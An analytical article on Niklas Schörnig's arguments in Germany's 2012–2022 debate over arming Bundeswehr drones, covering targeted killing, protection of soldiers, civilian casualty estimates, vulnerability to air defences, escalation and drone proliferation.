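# Niklas Schörnig's arguments in the German debate on arming Bundeswehr drones

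## What was Germany deciding, and what part did Schörnig play?

Niklas Schörnig is a political scientist and economist at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt (PRIF, in German HSFK). He studies military technology and its effects on international security. Berlin Science Week's *Niklas Schörnig* (2024) lists his subjects as drones, military AI and modern weapons systems. In 2013 and 2014 he wrote and testified on whether the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, should have drones that can fire missiles. A defence minister announced the plan for armed drones in August 2012, but a parliamentary committee did not approve the missiles until April 2022.

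Almost all of Schörnig's known contributions date from the first two years of that period. He was then a research associate at PRIF who also taught at Goethe University Frankfurt, and he had been writing about drones for some time. The reading list in his *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (2014), his written statement to the defence committee of the Bundestag (the German parliament), includes a 2010 article on "drone war" with Harald Müller and a 2012 article with Frank Sauer, which asked whether killer drones were the silver bullet of democratic warfare. PRIF also published his report on military robots, the hundredth in its series, in which he called for arms control to curb the spread of drones.

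### The aircraft

An armed drone is an aircraft that carries missiles or bombs and has nobody on board; a crew on the ground flies it by remote control. Schörnig used the term interchangeably with "combat drone" and "UCAS". The models in dispute belong to a class that air forces call MALE (medium altitude, long endurance). According to a Swiss government document on admin.ch, such aircraft stay up for more than 24 hours and can reach 10,000 metres or more, though they often fly much lower so that their sensors are fully effective. Carrying guided weapons reduces their endurance and the height they can reach. They are much less able to protect themselves than fighter jets.

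Schörnig explained in a 2013 essay that arming drones makes attacks faster. The crew of an unarmed drone can watch a target for hours but must call in another aircraft to attack it. With missiles on board, the same crew can strike almost immediately after finding a target. The essay appeared in *High-Tech-Kriege*, a conference reader from the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, the political foundation of the German Greens.

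Germany already had unarmed drones, among them the Israeli Heron 1. The Bundeswehr had used such aircraft for reconnaissance for many years, in Afghanistan and later in Mali, according to *Bald auch bewaffnete Drohnen für die Bundeswehr?* (2020) by the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH. The Heron TP, also Israeli, is a large surveillance drone built to be able to carry weapons. The defence ministry required that ability in any drone that was to be used until a later, permanent model was available. The government dated this requirement to 26 February 2013 in the Bundestag document *Beschaffung bewaffnungsfähiger Drohnen nach Ende der „gesellschaftlichen Debatte“* (2014), its answer to questions from the Left Party. It wrote that it had not considered leasing the Heron 1 for this role because the aircraft did not meet the forces' requirements.

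A "weapons-capable" drone can carry weapons but is not necessarily armed. The distinction mattered a good deal in German politics because it allowed a government to acquire the aircraft first and leave the vote on the missiles to a later parliament.

### De Maizière's plan and Schörnig's first replies

Defence minister Thomas de Maizière, a Christian Democrat, opened the debate. According to Daase (2012), in *Die Drohnen des Herrn de Maizière*, he planned to lease drones until 2015, then buy some, and from 2020 fly a European model developed with Britain and France. The timing was not entirely his choice. Days earlier, the television magazine *Panorama* had broadcast a critical report titled "Rearmament without debate", and questions at the next government press conference visibly embarrassed the ministry's deputy spokesman. De Maizière decided to defend the plan openly and, in doing so,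 called weapons "ethically neutral".

That made things worse for the minister, who soon took back part of the claim but held to it for existing drones. In his chapter for the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's book *High-Tech-Kriege* (November 2013), Schörnig cites the ethicist Bernhard Koch, who called applying ethical categories to things a category mistake, since ethics judges actions, characters and virtues. Schörnig objected instead that the minister's phrase had drawn everybody into an argument about whether the drones of 2013 were ethically acceptable, while questions about security and later generations of drones were no longer being discussed.

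He set this out on 21 March 2013 in a blog essay, *Vom Ende her denken!* ("Think from the end!"). He wrote that the debate looked like a mock battle because the decision had essentially been made and only the date of purchase was open. The capability requirement of 26 February lends his suspicion some support but does not prove it, because such a requirement commits nobody to a purchase. In September 2014 the government was still telling parliament that it had not decided how to proceed. The essay closes by warning that anyone who "hastily" speaks up for armed drones prepares a path leading blindly into dangerous uncertainties. He objects there to haste, and does not say what someone who considered the question more slowly should conclude.

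In June 2013 Schörnig published an essay commissioned by the Böll Foundation, "We need the drone debate", with the subtitle "But do we need the drone?" He does not answer that question. He spends most of the essay explaining why the debate had broken out when it did, and ends by asking for a broader one. That month he also spoke and moderated at the foundation's annual foreign policy conference, which the organisers described as the first sizeable public conference in Germany on digital warfare. His chapter in the November book is a longer version of the essay, in which he asks the ministry a more pointed question: if the drones were to protect German ground troops, and those troops were leaving Afghanistan, where did it expect to need the drones next?

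Schörnig also contributed a chapter and a lecture in these months. The chapter, in the 2013 edition of the annual peace report *Friedensgutachten*, is subtitled "Dangers of procuring armed drones" and takes its main title from an ominous couplet in Wilhelm Busch's children's story *Max und Moritz*. He gave the lecture in Munich on 25 January 2014. In his slides, *Revolution Military Affairs* (2014), he first presented the supporters' case (better observation, more precise missiles, fewer civilian deaths, fewer losses on one's own side) and then the problems.

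### The hearing of June 2014

After the election of September 2013, the Christian Democrats formed a coalition with the Social Democrats (SPD), whose party executive had come out against armed drones that year. As Reuter notes in *Wen schützen Kampfdrohnen?*, their coalition agreement was evasive about whether to buy them. The parties rejected killings that break international law, promised to work for a ban on fully automated weapons, and agreed to examine the legal, security and ethical questions carefully before acquiring anything. This examination was to include a public hearing of the defence committee, which the government expressly welcomed.

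The committee met on 30 June 2014 for an afternoon session of four hours. The notice of the meeting, the Bundestag's *Mitteilung* (2014), names eight experts and one association:

- Marcel Dickow of the Stiftung Wissenschaft und Politik (SWP), a Berlin research institute on foreign and security policy
- Christoph Marischka of the Informationsstelle Militarisierung (IMI), an antimilitarist group in Tübingen
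- Schörnig, for PRIF
- the law professors Thilo Marauhn, Wolff Heintschel von Heinegg and Elmar Giemulla, the last a specialist in aviation law
- Hellmut Königshaus, the Bundestag's commissioner for the armed forces
- Lieutenant General Hans-Werner Fritz, who commanded the Bundeswehr's operations abroad
- the Deutscher BundeswehrVerband, the soldiers' association

On paper, the lawyers and the people who spoke from or for the armed forces outnumbered the researchers and campaigners two to one. It is harder to establish how each of them argued before the committee. Dickow's position is clear from an earlier paper with Hilmar Linnenkamp, which the Böll Foundation reprinted. They wanted Germany to keep the unarmed Heron, avoid rushing to buy American drones that could carry weapons, and develop a European surveillance aircraft for the years after 2020. Schörnig reports that they also wanted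 armed drones outlawed altogether. In his statement to the committee, Dickow noted that the air force and other supporters argued mostly from one scenario, close air support, meaning attacks from the air to help soldiers fighting an enemy on the ground. Marischka criticised the same argument from further left, objecting that people who spoke of protecting soldiers were also discussing, as a matter of course, the use of explosive weapons in civilian areas. A brief search found no statements from the lawyers, the general, the commissioner or the soldiers' association, so a fuller account of the participants' positions would be guesswork.

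In his own six-page paper, Schörnig doubts most of the supporters' arguments and warns that the spread of armed drones could make escalation more likely. He also describes armed drones as the first step on a slippery slope towards autonomous weapons, which would select and attack targets without a human decision. Despite these objections, he does not advise against the purchase. He asks the committee to treat the hearing as a continuation of the debate, not its end, and wants Germany to campaign abroad for limits on armed drones "independently of its own decision" about buying them.

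Schörnig suggests caps on range or payload, stricter export rules, and binding promises to use armed drones only to protect one's own troops in close air support. Such a promise would matter only to a country that had armed drones. He also thought it unrealistic to expect states that already owned them to give them up. The year before, he had written in a footnote to the Böll chapter that Dickow and Linnenkamp "go further" in calling for a ban, so by his own account he stopped short of their position. It would be fair to call him a sceptic of the purchase, but not an opponent, because he did not say that Germany should reject it.

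Schörnig wanted to prolong the debate, but Ursula von der Leyen, de Maizière's successor as minister and also a Christian Democrat, took a position within about two days of the hearing. She spoke out for weapons-capable drones in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* before parliament debated the subject on 2 July. *Der Spiegel* had reported her intention on 28 June, before any expert had spoken. These dates come from the Left Party's preface to its questions, and the party had an interest in making the hearing look like a formality. But the government did little to dispel that impression. When the Left asked how the hearing had influenced the decision, the government answered that it had made a "valuable contribution".

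### From the lease to the missiles

In 2018 Germany's parliament approved the lease of five Heron TP drones to fill the gap until the planned Eurodrone was available, but arming them was put off. That year, a new agreement between the same coalition parties again rejected unlawful killings, "also by drones". Schüller (2020) quotes this wording against the government in *Werkzeuge für den Völkerrechtsbruch*. FIfF-Kommunikation (2020), a magazine critical of the project, put the cost of the lease at more than a billion euros. The drones' main purpose was to escort soldiers, for instance on patrol, but SWP (2020) pointed out that five aircraft could not cover all the Bundeswehr's convoys and camps.

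The coalition had also promised a thorough legal and ethical assessment before anyone armed the drones. The ministry took this up in 2020, and Forum DL21's *Anschaffung bewaffneter Kampfdrohnen* (2020), a paper from the left wing of the SPD, gives the sequence of events. The ministry held a public debate from 11 May to 3 June, under the hashtag #Drohnendebatte2020, and sent parliament a report with its recommendation on 3 July. Its draft principles put the pilot in the area of operations. The defence committee then heard experts on 5 October. The Max-Planck-Institut für ausländisches öffentliches Recht und Völkerrecht, an institute for international law in Heidelberg, found no rule in international or constitutional law that forbids acquiring armed drones, according to its *Stellungnahme im Rahmen der Anhörung*, a statement for a hearing on the same subject. Afterwards the SPD's members on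 the committee backed arming the drones, against the party executive's line of 2013, as Forum DL21 (2020) noted with alarm.

It is unclear whether Schörnig had any part in this. IFSH described the guests at the ministry's opening event only by type (defence and arms experts, international lawyers, church representatives), and the full list of experts for 5 October was not found. The five experts whom the Bundestag's subcommittee on disarmament invited in November 2019 included Dickow and Sauer but not Schörnig, according to the Bundestag's *Liste der Sachverständigen* (2019). A brief search also found no radio, television or press interviews with him on armed drones between 2012 and 2020 and no posts on the PRIF blog, which is weak evidence that he gave or wrote none. He was still active in the field, co-editing a book on cyberwar in 2019 that Frey (2021) cites. Opponents of the drones also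 still used his work, and IMI (2019) quoted him on the limits of their precision.

In December 2020, the SPD leadership overruled its own defence specialists and blocked the arming of the drones. Norbert Walter-Borjans, the party's co-leader, said that the line between defending soldiers' lives and killing with a joystick was extremely thin, and that parliament had not debated the matter enough. Fritz Felgentreu, the SPD parliamentary group's defence spokesman, who had supported arming the drones, resigned from that post. Dempsey (2021), in *Why Germany’s Soldiers Are Denied Armed Drones*, saw the affair as electioneering, and Claudia Major of SWP rejected the claim that the debate had been too short. Walter-Borjans's call for more debate resembled Schörnig's request of 2014, though nothing connects the two. It was also weaker by then, because Schörnig had asked for more time less than two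 years after the minister's announcement, while Walter-Borjans did so after eight years and two expert hearings.

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 ended the blockade. The chancellor was now Olaf Scholz, a Social Democrat, and on 6 April the defence committee approved 140 missiles for the Heron TP for 152.6 million euros, as AFP reported in *Germany to get weaponised drones for the first time* (2022). Sixty were for training and eighty for operations, with delivery expected within two years. In 2020 the ministry had wanted the missiles to protect soldiers in places like Afghanistan and Mali, but its 2022 paper for the committee cited the threat from Russia, which has air defences that can shoot such aircraft down.

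## How did he judge targeted killing and the case for buying?

US strikes on suspected terrorists in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia influenced the German debate from the start, as Ulrike Franke and Sophie Scheidt observe in *Zur aktuellen Drohnendebatte* (2020). Franke works at the European Council on Foreign Relations and Scheidt at a think tank of the Bundeswehr's staff college. They complain that Germans often confused the technology with the way Americans used it. Schörnig mostly avoided that confusion. He thought the US strikes were probably illegal, but he neither treated them as an argument against the aircraft nor expected Germany to copy them.

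In *Vom Ende her denken! Woran es der deutschen Drohnendebatte mangelt* (March 2013), Schörnig first judged drones by the law of war, which requires armies to distinguish fighters from civilians and to keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain. States have outlawed chemical weapons and landmines because they break these rules. Drones, he wrote, are less "surgical" than their supporters would like but certainly no less accurate than other weapons. A state that uses them only within an armed conflict permitted by international law therefore breaks no rule. He concluded that the drones of 2013 were probably ethically problematic, but not unethical by the criteria of the law of war.

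He also considered many people's unease about pilots killing from a great distance. Some ask what separates such a pilot from an insurgent who hides a bomb by the roadside. Schörnig replied that soldiers once despised artillery and snipers for the same reason, and later stopped. He expected the German dispute to fade in the same way once politicians made clear that drones would never operate outside armed conflicts in the legal sense. This is a forecast about public opinion, and it leaves open whether the unease is justified. *Autonome Drohnen*, a later article he wrote with Bernhard Koch, returns to the ethics and compares two versions of just war theory, which give different answers on when a state may use drones.

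He judged the US strikes outside such conflicts differently. He reported that European international lawyers largely agreed that these killings broke international law, and that the CIA's part in many of them made their legality even more doubtful. Even Bayer and Meissner (2020), who disagree with the critics of drones, note that prevailing legal opinion rejects targeted killing outside areas of operation.

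### Would Germany follow the United States?

Peter Singer, the American author of *Wired for War*, warned Germans not to rely on the memory of the Second World War to keep them from targeted killing, because people had made the same argument before the Bundeswehr joined NATO's operations in the Balkans in the 1990s. Schörnig replied in his June 2013 essay for the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung that Singer had overlooked a fundamental difference between the German and American governments' views of the law. Most German and European lawyers criticised the American view, so Schörnig did not expect Berlin to adopt it.

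This reply is weaker than it looks, because Singer argued that German governments revise their limits under pressure, and they can revise a legal position too. Schörnig's evidence was also more about lawyers than ministers. In 2013, when the Green member of parliament Hans-Christian Ströbele asked the government about targeted killing by drone, it declined to give a general assessment and said it could judge only individual cases. Großklaus, in *The Bundeswehr's new drones and the old question of targeted killing*, calls this evasion dangerous, because the legal question depends on whether the "war on terror" is a war. He also recounts the case of Bünyamin E., a German citizen killed by a US drone strike in the Afghan-Pakistani border region in 2010. Federal prosecutors brought no charges because they considered him an armed combatant, not a protected civilian.

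In March, Schörnig had called his confidence in the government "perhaps" too generous, and he noted that it had yet to make a crystal-clear statement of where the line lay.

Seven years later Schüller argued that Germany's own legal positions were already too permissive. His first example is the letter Germany sent to the UN Security Council in December 2015 to justify flying Tornado jets over Syria. Germany invoked collective self-defence after the Islamic State attacks in France. Schüller took this to imply that a state may use force in self-defence against a non-state group on the territory of a country that has not consented, if that country has lost control of the area. If Germany applied the same reasoning to armed drones, he wrote, the Bundeswehr could pursue such groups almost anywhere.

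Schüller's second piece of evidence is a lawsuit over drone strikes before the higher administrative court in Münster. The defence ministry represented the government and, by Schüller's account, supported the American doctrine of preventive self-defence, even against a future attack whose details nobody knows. The court disagreed in March 2019 and required an immediate danger. Schüller is not a neutral source, since he works for the human rights organisation ECCHR, which initiated and supported the case. He also does not show that any German government was planning such killings. But Schörnig's answer to Singer relied on a firm difference between the German and American legal positions, and this evidence suggests that the difference had become small.

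In July 2020, the defence ministry (BMVg) assured parliament in its *Bericht des Bundesministeriums der Verteidigung an den Deutschen Bundestag zur Debatte* that killings outside the law contradict everything the Bundeswehr stands for and are out of the question under any circumstances. That comes close to the statement Schörnig had found lacking in 2013. But he had expected politicians to confine drones to armed conflicts, while the ministry also envisaged using them outside such conflicts wherever international law permits force, for example under a Security Council resolution. Its draft principles narrow this a good deal. Beyond legitimate military targets, crews may as a rule attack people only to avert a danger to life or limb.

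Still, a promise to kill nobody unlawfully is only as strict as the government's interpretation of the law, and Schüller objected to that interpretation. Parliament is a stronger obstacle because it must approve every armed deployment abroad. The ministry pointed out that Germany could insist, even within a multinational force, on keeping its drones inside the mandated area. That would hinder the cross-border hunt for terrorists that Schüller feared in Mali and the Sahel, unless parliament voted to allow it.

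The debate moved in the direction Singer had feared. *Die Legitimität gezielter Tötungen im Wandel* (Heaphy 2025) finds that German discussion of targeted killing became more pragmatic between 2010 and 2022 and gave more weight to security interests, while human rights concerns remained relevant. Heaphy also sees European security policies moving closer to the US doctrine. Schörnig had expected no such reinterpretation. However, Heaphy studies debates and policies, and a more pragmatic debate does not mean that Germany is close to ordering targeted killings.

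### Protecting soldiers, and saving money

In his 2014 statement to the defence committee, Schörnig listed five arguments for buying armed drones. Supporters said the drones would protect soldiers, cost less than manned aircraft, strike more precisely, make it easier to obey the law of war, and help defend Germany and its allies.

Of the arguments for buying armed drones, he took the protection of soldiers most seriously. He wrote that a democratic state that sends its citizens into danger owes them a high degree of protection, whether they are soldiers, police officers or firefighters. He did not dispute that armed drones could provide some protection, but he objected that this argument does not automatically outweigh every other consideration. If military superiority always protects one's own troops, he argued, then the need to protect them can justify any weapon. Parliament would therefore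 have to weigh the hoped-for protection against the dangers in each case. The year before, he had also asked what would become of this protection once the enemy had armed drones too.

The ministry's best example in reply is an attack on the German camp at Kunduz in Afghanistan on 31 August 2019. The crew of an unarmed Heron 1 watched Taliban fighters set up a launching position and fire eight 107-millimetre rockets, four of which landed inside the camp. The ministry argued that soldiers with an armed drone could have attacked the launchers at once. It made a similar case for convoys, where a drone already accompanying the vehicles could intervene in an ambush while a fighter jet was still on its way. Drone crews told the ministry that in such moments they sat in their container "condemned to watch".

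Kunduz illustrates the gap between seeing an attack and being able to stop it. It is a slightly awkward example because nobody was hurt, and the ministry itself credits the unarmed drone's warning. With worse luck, four rockets inside a camp could have killed people despite the warning, so the argument for arming drones still holds. But one incident cannot show how often such situations arise or whether other weapons would have been enough.

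Critics challenged that second point. In Universität Paderborn's *Technikforscherin Prof. Dr. Jutta Weber über die Gefahren von Kampfdrohnen*, Weber, who studies technology, complained that three defence ministers in a row had invoked the protection of soldiers without explaining it properly, and said that other means could protect reconnaissance missions. Allies were one such means, and Franke and Scheidt note that armed American drones supported German soldiers in Afghanistan at least twice. The ministry answered that partners had few of these aircraft and often needed them elsewhere. In its statement to the Bundestag, the Max-Planck-Institut cautioned that, legally, armed drones are weapons that allow active intervention and so differ from passive protective equipment. A better armoured vehicle protects its crew and threatens nobody, so Schörnig was right to ask that the dangers be weighed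 here.

Schörnig was sceptical of the cost argument because it lacked evidence. He granted that drones were cheaper to buy than fighter jets, but considered the comparison lopsided because drones could do only a fraction of a jet's work. Future drones able to replace jets in more missions might cost more than the jets. Franke and Scheidt also call the question disputed, because the answer depends on the mission. Saving money was not one of the two main reasons the ministry gave in 2020 for arming drones, which were better protection of lives and a faster response.

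### Counting civilians

When supporters called drones precise, they usually meant that fewer civilians die in air strikes. Schörnig found this plausible in theory but unproven in practice. In the slides for his Munich lecture, he had already listed endurance and real-time data as military advantages of drones without qualification, but added "according to supporters" to "high precision".

The available figures came from the American campaign, mostly from Pakistan. Schörnig drew on two counts, one by the Long War Journal, an American outlet he describes as conservative, and one by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in Britain. The table lists the civilian shares of the dead in order. The 14% and 29% figures are calculated from his June 2013 essay, which cites the Bureau's count of between 411 and 884 civilians among about 3,000 dead.

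| Civilians among the dead | Whose count | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| about 5.7% | Long War Journal | Pakistan since 2006 |
| 11% | Bureau, lowest share | Pakistan, 2004–2014 |
| about 14% | Bureau, low estimate | 411 of about 3,000 |
| about 25% | Bureau, as cited in March 2013 | "about one in four" in Pakistan |
| about 29% | Bureau, high estimate | 884 of about 3,000 |
| 41% | Bureau, highest share | Pakistan, 2004–2014 |

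The highest share is about seven times the lowest. Much of that spread arises within the Bureau's own data, because it published low and high estimates both for civilians and for everyone killed. If the total is held at 3,000, using 884 civilians instead of 411 doubles the share. If the total also varies, the share ranges from 11% (411 of about 3,700 dead) to 41% (884 of about 2,150). This reconstruction is rough because the Bureau's 2014 figures cover a slightly longer period. A writer could cite the Bureau for any share in that range. Schörnig did something similar in March 2013, when he gave "one in four" without a range. He was more careful in June, and by 2014 he was explaining in a footnote how the shares came about.

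Showing that drones spare civilians would require comparing them with manned aircraft on similar missions, and none of these numbers allows that comparison. UN figures for Afghanistan come a little closer. Strutynski reports in *Umkämpfte Drohnen* that allied air attacks killed 49 civilians there in the first half of 2013, 15 of them in drone attacks. But without the number of attacks by each kind of aircraft, nobody can calculate civilian deaths per attack, and Strutynski doubts that the count was reliable.

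Schörnig was also cautious because targeted killing differs from close air support, the use the Bundeswehr had in mind. In a targeted killing, the crew can circle for hours and choose the best moment to fire, so the drone's strengths matter most. A patrol under fire cannot wait for civilians to leave the street. Even a very low share of civilians among those killed in Pakistan would therefore have been little evidence of the risk to civilians in close air support.

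That argument is sound but incomplete, because Pakistan was a favourable case only in technical terms. Franke and Scheidt stress that political rules strongly affect how many civilians die. Britain followed a policy of zero civilian casualties in Afghanistan, and its drones there killed far fewer civilians per mission than American drones did in Pakistan. British crews fired on only 7% of their flights. By this reasoning, the Pakistani figures might even overstate the danger from German drones. Franke and Scheidt conclude that drones can be more precise than manned aircraft if commanders use them properly, and Franke (2021) repeats that this does not happen automatically. Schörnig held a similar view, that drones were no less accurate than other weapons but that nobody had shown them to be more accurate.

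IMI (2019) cites a 2010 paper in which Schörnig argued that attackers cancel out the gain in accuracy when they use heavier bombs to make sure of killing an important target. The ministry, however, had chosen the Heron TP largely because it could carry weapons with a small explosive effect. Franke and Scheidt consider the standard 250-kilogram bomb on manned aircraft too powerful for most situations. For the use that Germany described, the small warhead is a better argument than any count from Pakistan.

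Schörnig gave no separate answer to the fourth argument, that drones make it easier to obey the law of war. He treated it as an extension of the claim about precision, and presumably thought it had the same weakness. In 2020 the defence ministry (BMVg) supported the argument independently of precision, by describing its procedure for a strike. The crew's video also goes to a command post, where an officer checks the rules of engagement and a legal adviser can follow events. In a multinational force, each country's representative can veto the strike. The commander on the ground then normally calls for the shot, and the drone stays to record the damage. Drone crews therefore get much more help than a jet pilot who has seconds to identify a target.

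This is a real advantage, and Schörnig's paper does not deal with it. But the draft principles, which normally require an officer to approve each strike with legal advice, make an exception for self-defence. That exception would presumably cover an ambushed patrol, so the safeguard is least certain in the situation the ministry used to justify the purchase. Schörnig's doubt about precision in combat still applies there.

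### The Heron TP against an enemy with air defences

Schörnig rejected the fifth argument outright. The Predator, the Reaper and the Heron TP, he wrote, are practically unsuitable for contested airspace, where an enemy can shoot aircraft down. If Germany or NATO had to defend itself, it would probably face an enemy with serious air defences. He called such a war unlikely, only months after Russia had annexed Crimea. That judgement looks weaker today, but his argument does not depend on it.

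For years the defence ministry (BMVg) hardly needed to contradict him. In its 2020 answers to questions from an online chat, it pointed to the continuing need for crisis and stabilisation missions and planned for up to two areas of operation. Franke and Scheidt, who were sympathetic to the purchase, listed vulnerability to air defences among the limits of such drones.

That changed in 2022, when the ministry justified the missiles by the Russian threat. In the passages of its paper that AFP quotes, the ministry appeals to state interests "of a political nature" but does not explain how an aircraft with a wingspan of 26 metres would survive against Russian air defences. DLR's *#DrohnenDebatte2022*, a study of how a changed sense of threat affected the debate, also takes February 2022 as the dividing line. Most likely, the invasion removed the political obstacle to a purchase that the ministry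 had wanted all along for other missions.

A brief search found no systematic study of how drones of this size have fared in wars since 2022, but the widely known evidence mostly supports Schörnig. Ukraine's Turkish-made Bayraktar TB2s, which are smaller than the Heron TP, destroyed Russian vehicles and air defence systems in the first weeks of the invasion, but became rare over the front once Russia had organised its defences. In Yemen, the Houthi movement has repeatedly shot down American Reapers, although it is far less well armed than Russia. The TB2's early successes show that such drones can do damage while an enemy's air defences are still disorganised or have gaps. A German crew could perhaps exploit such weaknesses, or use the Heron TP's sensors from well behind the front, though the drone would not need missiles for the latter.

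## Why did he expect armed drones to make escalation more likely?

Schörnig thought the German debate had neglected international security, so he concentrated on it in his 2014 statement to the defence committee. He argued that taking the pilot out of all danger during an attack was a radical break, while supporters of the purchase saw the armed drone as one more step in a long history of fighting from further away. He compared the drone's possible effect on warfare with that of the rifle, and listed several ways in which armed drones could make fighting more likely or make it spread. The list takes up barely a page and describes no actual crisis, so readers have to infer some of the steps in his reasoning.

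### Bolder attacks and nervous neighbours

A government that sends a crewed aircraft on a secret mission over another country risks the pilot's death or capture. In 1960 the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and captured its pilot, and a summit meeting collapsed over the affair. A government that loses a drone loses money and suffers some embarrassment. Schörnig inferred that governments with drones would accept riskier missions, whether covert or openly offensive. His example was "decapitation", or attacks on an enemy's political and military leaders. He called this destabilising without saying why. The usual reasoning is that leaders who expect to die in the first hours of a war have a motive to strike first.

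In his June 2013 essay for the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, Schörnig grouped drones with special forces and cyberattacks as "Obama's way of war", a kind of covert fighting that even a critical public would notice only as background noise. The American campaign in Pakistan and Yemen fits that description well.

The argument about leaders is harder to reconcile with his view that the drones of the time were of little use in contested airspace, since most governments whose leaders would be worth targeting have serious air defences. He must have had later, stealthier drones in mind, or badly defended targets. In January 2020 an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad, and Iran fired missiles at American bases in Iraq in return. Schörnig had feared this kind of sequence, but the drone met no air defences over Baghdad, and a crewed aircraft could have made the same attack.

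Schörnig also wrote that in regions that were already heavily armed, armed drones could make neighbouring states feel more threatened by each other and speed up the fighting. A crew that can fire as soon as it finds a target leaves both governments less time to work out whether an incident was a mistake. He gave no example in 2014, though his March 2013 essay had linked to a newspaper report on a drone race between China and Japan. The 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh fits his argument more closely. Azerbaijan used Turkish and Israeli drones to destroy much of Armenia's armour and retook territory it had lost in the 1990s. It had wanted that territory back for decades, so the drones probably increased its confidence more than they changed its aims.

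### Wars without losses

Schörnig's most developed argument is about democracies. In June 2013 he wrote that Western voters were less and less willing to see their soldiers die in conflicts that did not clearly serve national defence, so technology that kept soldiers safe gave governments military options the public would otherwise have rejected. In 2014 he warned that armed drones could feed the "illusion" of a quick war with few losses and so lower the threshold for using force.

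He had developed this argument earlier with Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University in Munich. In *Killer drones*, an article in the journal *Security Dialogue*, Sauer and Schörnig (2012) start from the finding that democracies almost never fight one another. One explanation goes back to Immanuel Kant, who thought that citizens who must fight and pay for a war would be very cautious about starting it. Sauer and Schörnig point out that cautious voters can still be won over if their government reduces the toll in lives and money. The habits that keep democracies at peace can therefore also lead to aggression, especially against states that are not democracies.

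Sauer and Schörnig expect drones to backfire on the democracies they seem to suit so well. Democratic governments want to limit military spending, avoid casualties in "wars of choice" such as humanitarian interventions, and respect the laws of war, and drones promise all three. But rivals copy the technology more cheaply than the pioneers developed it, and enemies who cannot reach the soldiers may attack civilians at home. Politicians also support missions they would have rejected if more of their own troops had been at risk. Sauer and Schörnig apply this last point even to unarmed drones, because they too give troops good information without danger. On that reasoning, the Heron 1 had already lowered Germany's threshold for military missions a little, and missiles would lower it further.

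Sauer and Schörnig took a list of 34 countries with medium or heavy drones and found that 24 were democracies by a standard index. Wealth could explain this high share, because rich countries are more likely both to be democracies and to afford drones. Sauer and Schörnig acknowledge this objection and answer that even rich states must choose what to buy. The count also does not test whether countries that own drones go to war more often. The article is a theoretical argument that draws on other people's research about casualties and public opinion.

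Their main example of a lower threshold is Libya in 2011. The White House argued that it did not need Congress to authorise the air campaign, partly because no ground troops were involved and no Americans were at risk. This is good evidence that keeping a country's own forces safe can weaken its parliament's control, but weaker evidence about drones, because the United States had opened the campaign with cruise missiles and crewed aircraft. Drones mattered more later. In an article that the Böll Foundation reprinted, Peter Singer counts more than 145 American drone strikes after the European allies had taken over the crewed part of the mission.

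Later events have also made the link between armed drones and democracy look weaker. According to CNTR Monitor's *Technical, Military, and Political Developments in the Field of Drones* (2024), a report from a research group to which PRIF belongs, only the United States, Israel and Britain had used armed drones by 2014. Seventeen more states had done so by 2023, including France but also Iran, Russia, the United Arab Emirates, Ethiopia and Sudan. Governments that worry much less about voters evidently want armed drones too, if only because drones are a cheap way to get an air force.

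The claim that drones lower the threshold for using force has better support in the case of targeted killing. In *Killing by Drones*, a paper for SWP, Rudolf judges that drones appear to have made the United States more willing to kill and to have widened the range of people it targets. He doubts that it would have sent teams to arrest or kill many of the people it attacked in Yemen. His judgement is plausible, although nobody can observe what would have happened without drones. But it concerns attacks on individuals, and a government that kills more suspects from the air is not necessarily more willing to start a war.

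Ulrike Franke, in Internationale Politik's *Drohnenkrieg* (2021), answers "perhaps" to the claim that armed drones make states readier for war. She can imagine such cases but finds the claim hard to prove or refute, since nobody can conquer territory with drones alone. She mentions Zack Beauchamp and Julian Savulescu's argument that a lower threshold for using force would also make humanitarian interventions more likely. She thinks the danger is small for Germany because parliament has a say over missions and a handful of Heron TPs would hardly change German politicians' wariness of force. The crews would also have to work in the area of operations, where they would still face some danger.

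That last point partly removes the condition Schörnig's argument depends on. Bayer and Meißner (2020), in *Bewaffnete Drohnen*, a paper from a Bundeswehr think tank, add that parliament's control depends on where a weapon takes effect, not on where the soldier operating it sits. A German chancellor could therefore not easily copy the American argument about Libya. Bayer and Meißner are less convincing when they dismiss the lower threshold as a possibility that politicians can avoid, because Schörnig was warning about a possibility and politicians were the people he was trying to persuade.

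These texts contain little about the opposite effect, that losing a drone may be easier to forgive than losing a pilot. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected deaths were out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. In wargames run by the American political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, national security professionals showed more restraint after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft. Governments may thus send drones into danger more readily but also find it easier to back down when they lose one. The side attacked by a drone has no such reason for restraint, and Iran retaliated after Soleimani's death.

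### Simple drones in many hands

Schörnig also worried that weaker opponents would use drones in unexpected ways. He wrote in March 2013 that buying a weapon first or owning the best version has not always brought a military advantage. He asked whether people should prepare for terrorist attacks with fairly simple drones, against civilians or Western politicians. In 2014 he added that Hamas and Hezbollah already had unmanned aircraft. This matters for escalation because a government may start a war trusting in its superior technology, and the enemy may then upset its plans with something cheap.

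His figures on the spread of drones cover all military models, most of them unarmed and many of them small. The US Government Accountability Office counted 76 states with such drones in 2012, and Singer counted 87 a year later, so part of the increase may come from differences in counting. More usefully, Singer also reported that 26 of the 87 had larger systems, including armed models and types that other countries had armed.

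The Bundestag's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, cited newer figures from a UN report in *Der Einsatz von bewaffneten Drohnen weltweit* (2020). The table shows them beside Schörnig's.

| Year | States | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 76 | any military drones | US count, in Schörnig |
| 2013 | 87 | any military drones | Singer, in Schörnig |
| 2020 | at least 102 | any military drones | Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages |
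| 2020 | about 40 | armed drones, owned or on order | Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages |
| 2021 | more than 20 | armed drones, owned | Internationale Politik |
| 2023 | 20 | armed drones, used at least once | CNTR Monitor |

Schörnig was right that other states would follow the example of arming drones. It is less clear whether this amounts to an arms race. Franke uses the term only for purchases that drive one another, and she sees few states buying armed drones because an enemy has done so. Bayer and Meißner likewise see no clear competition "yet". They add that a ruinous race is unlikely because drones are cheaper than crewed aircraft. But low prices also help a weapon spread, and Bayer and Meißner themselves expect a wave of buying.

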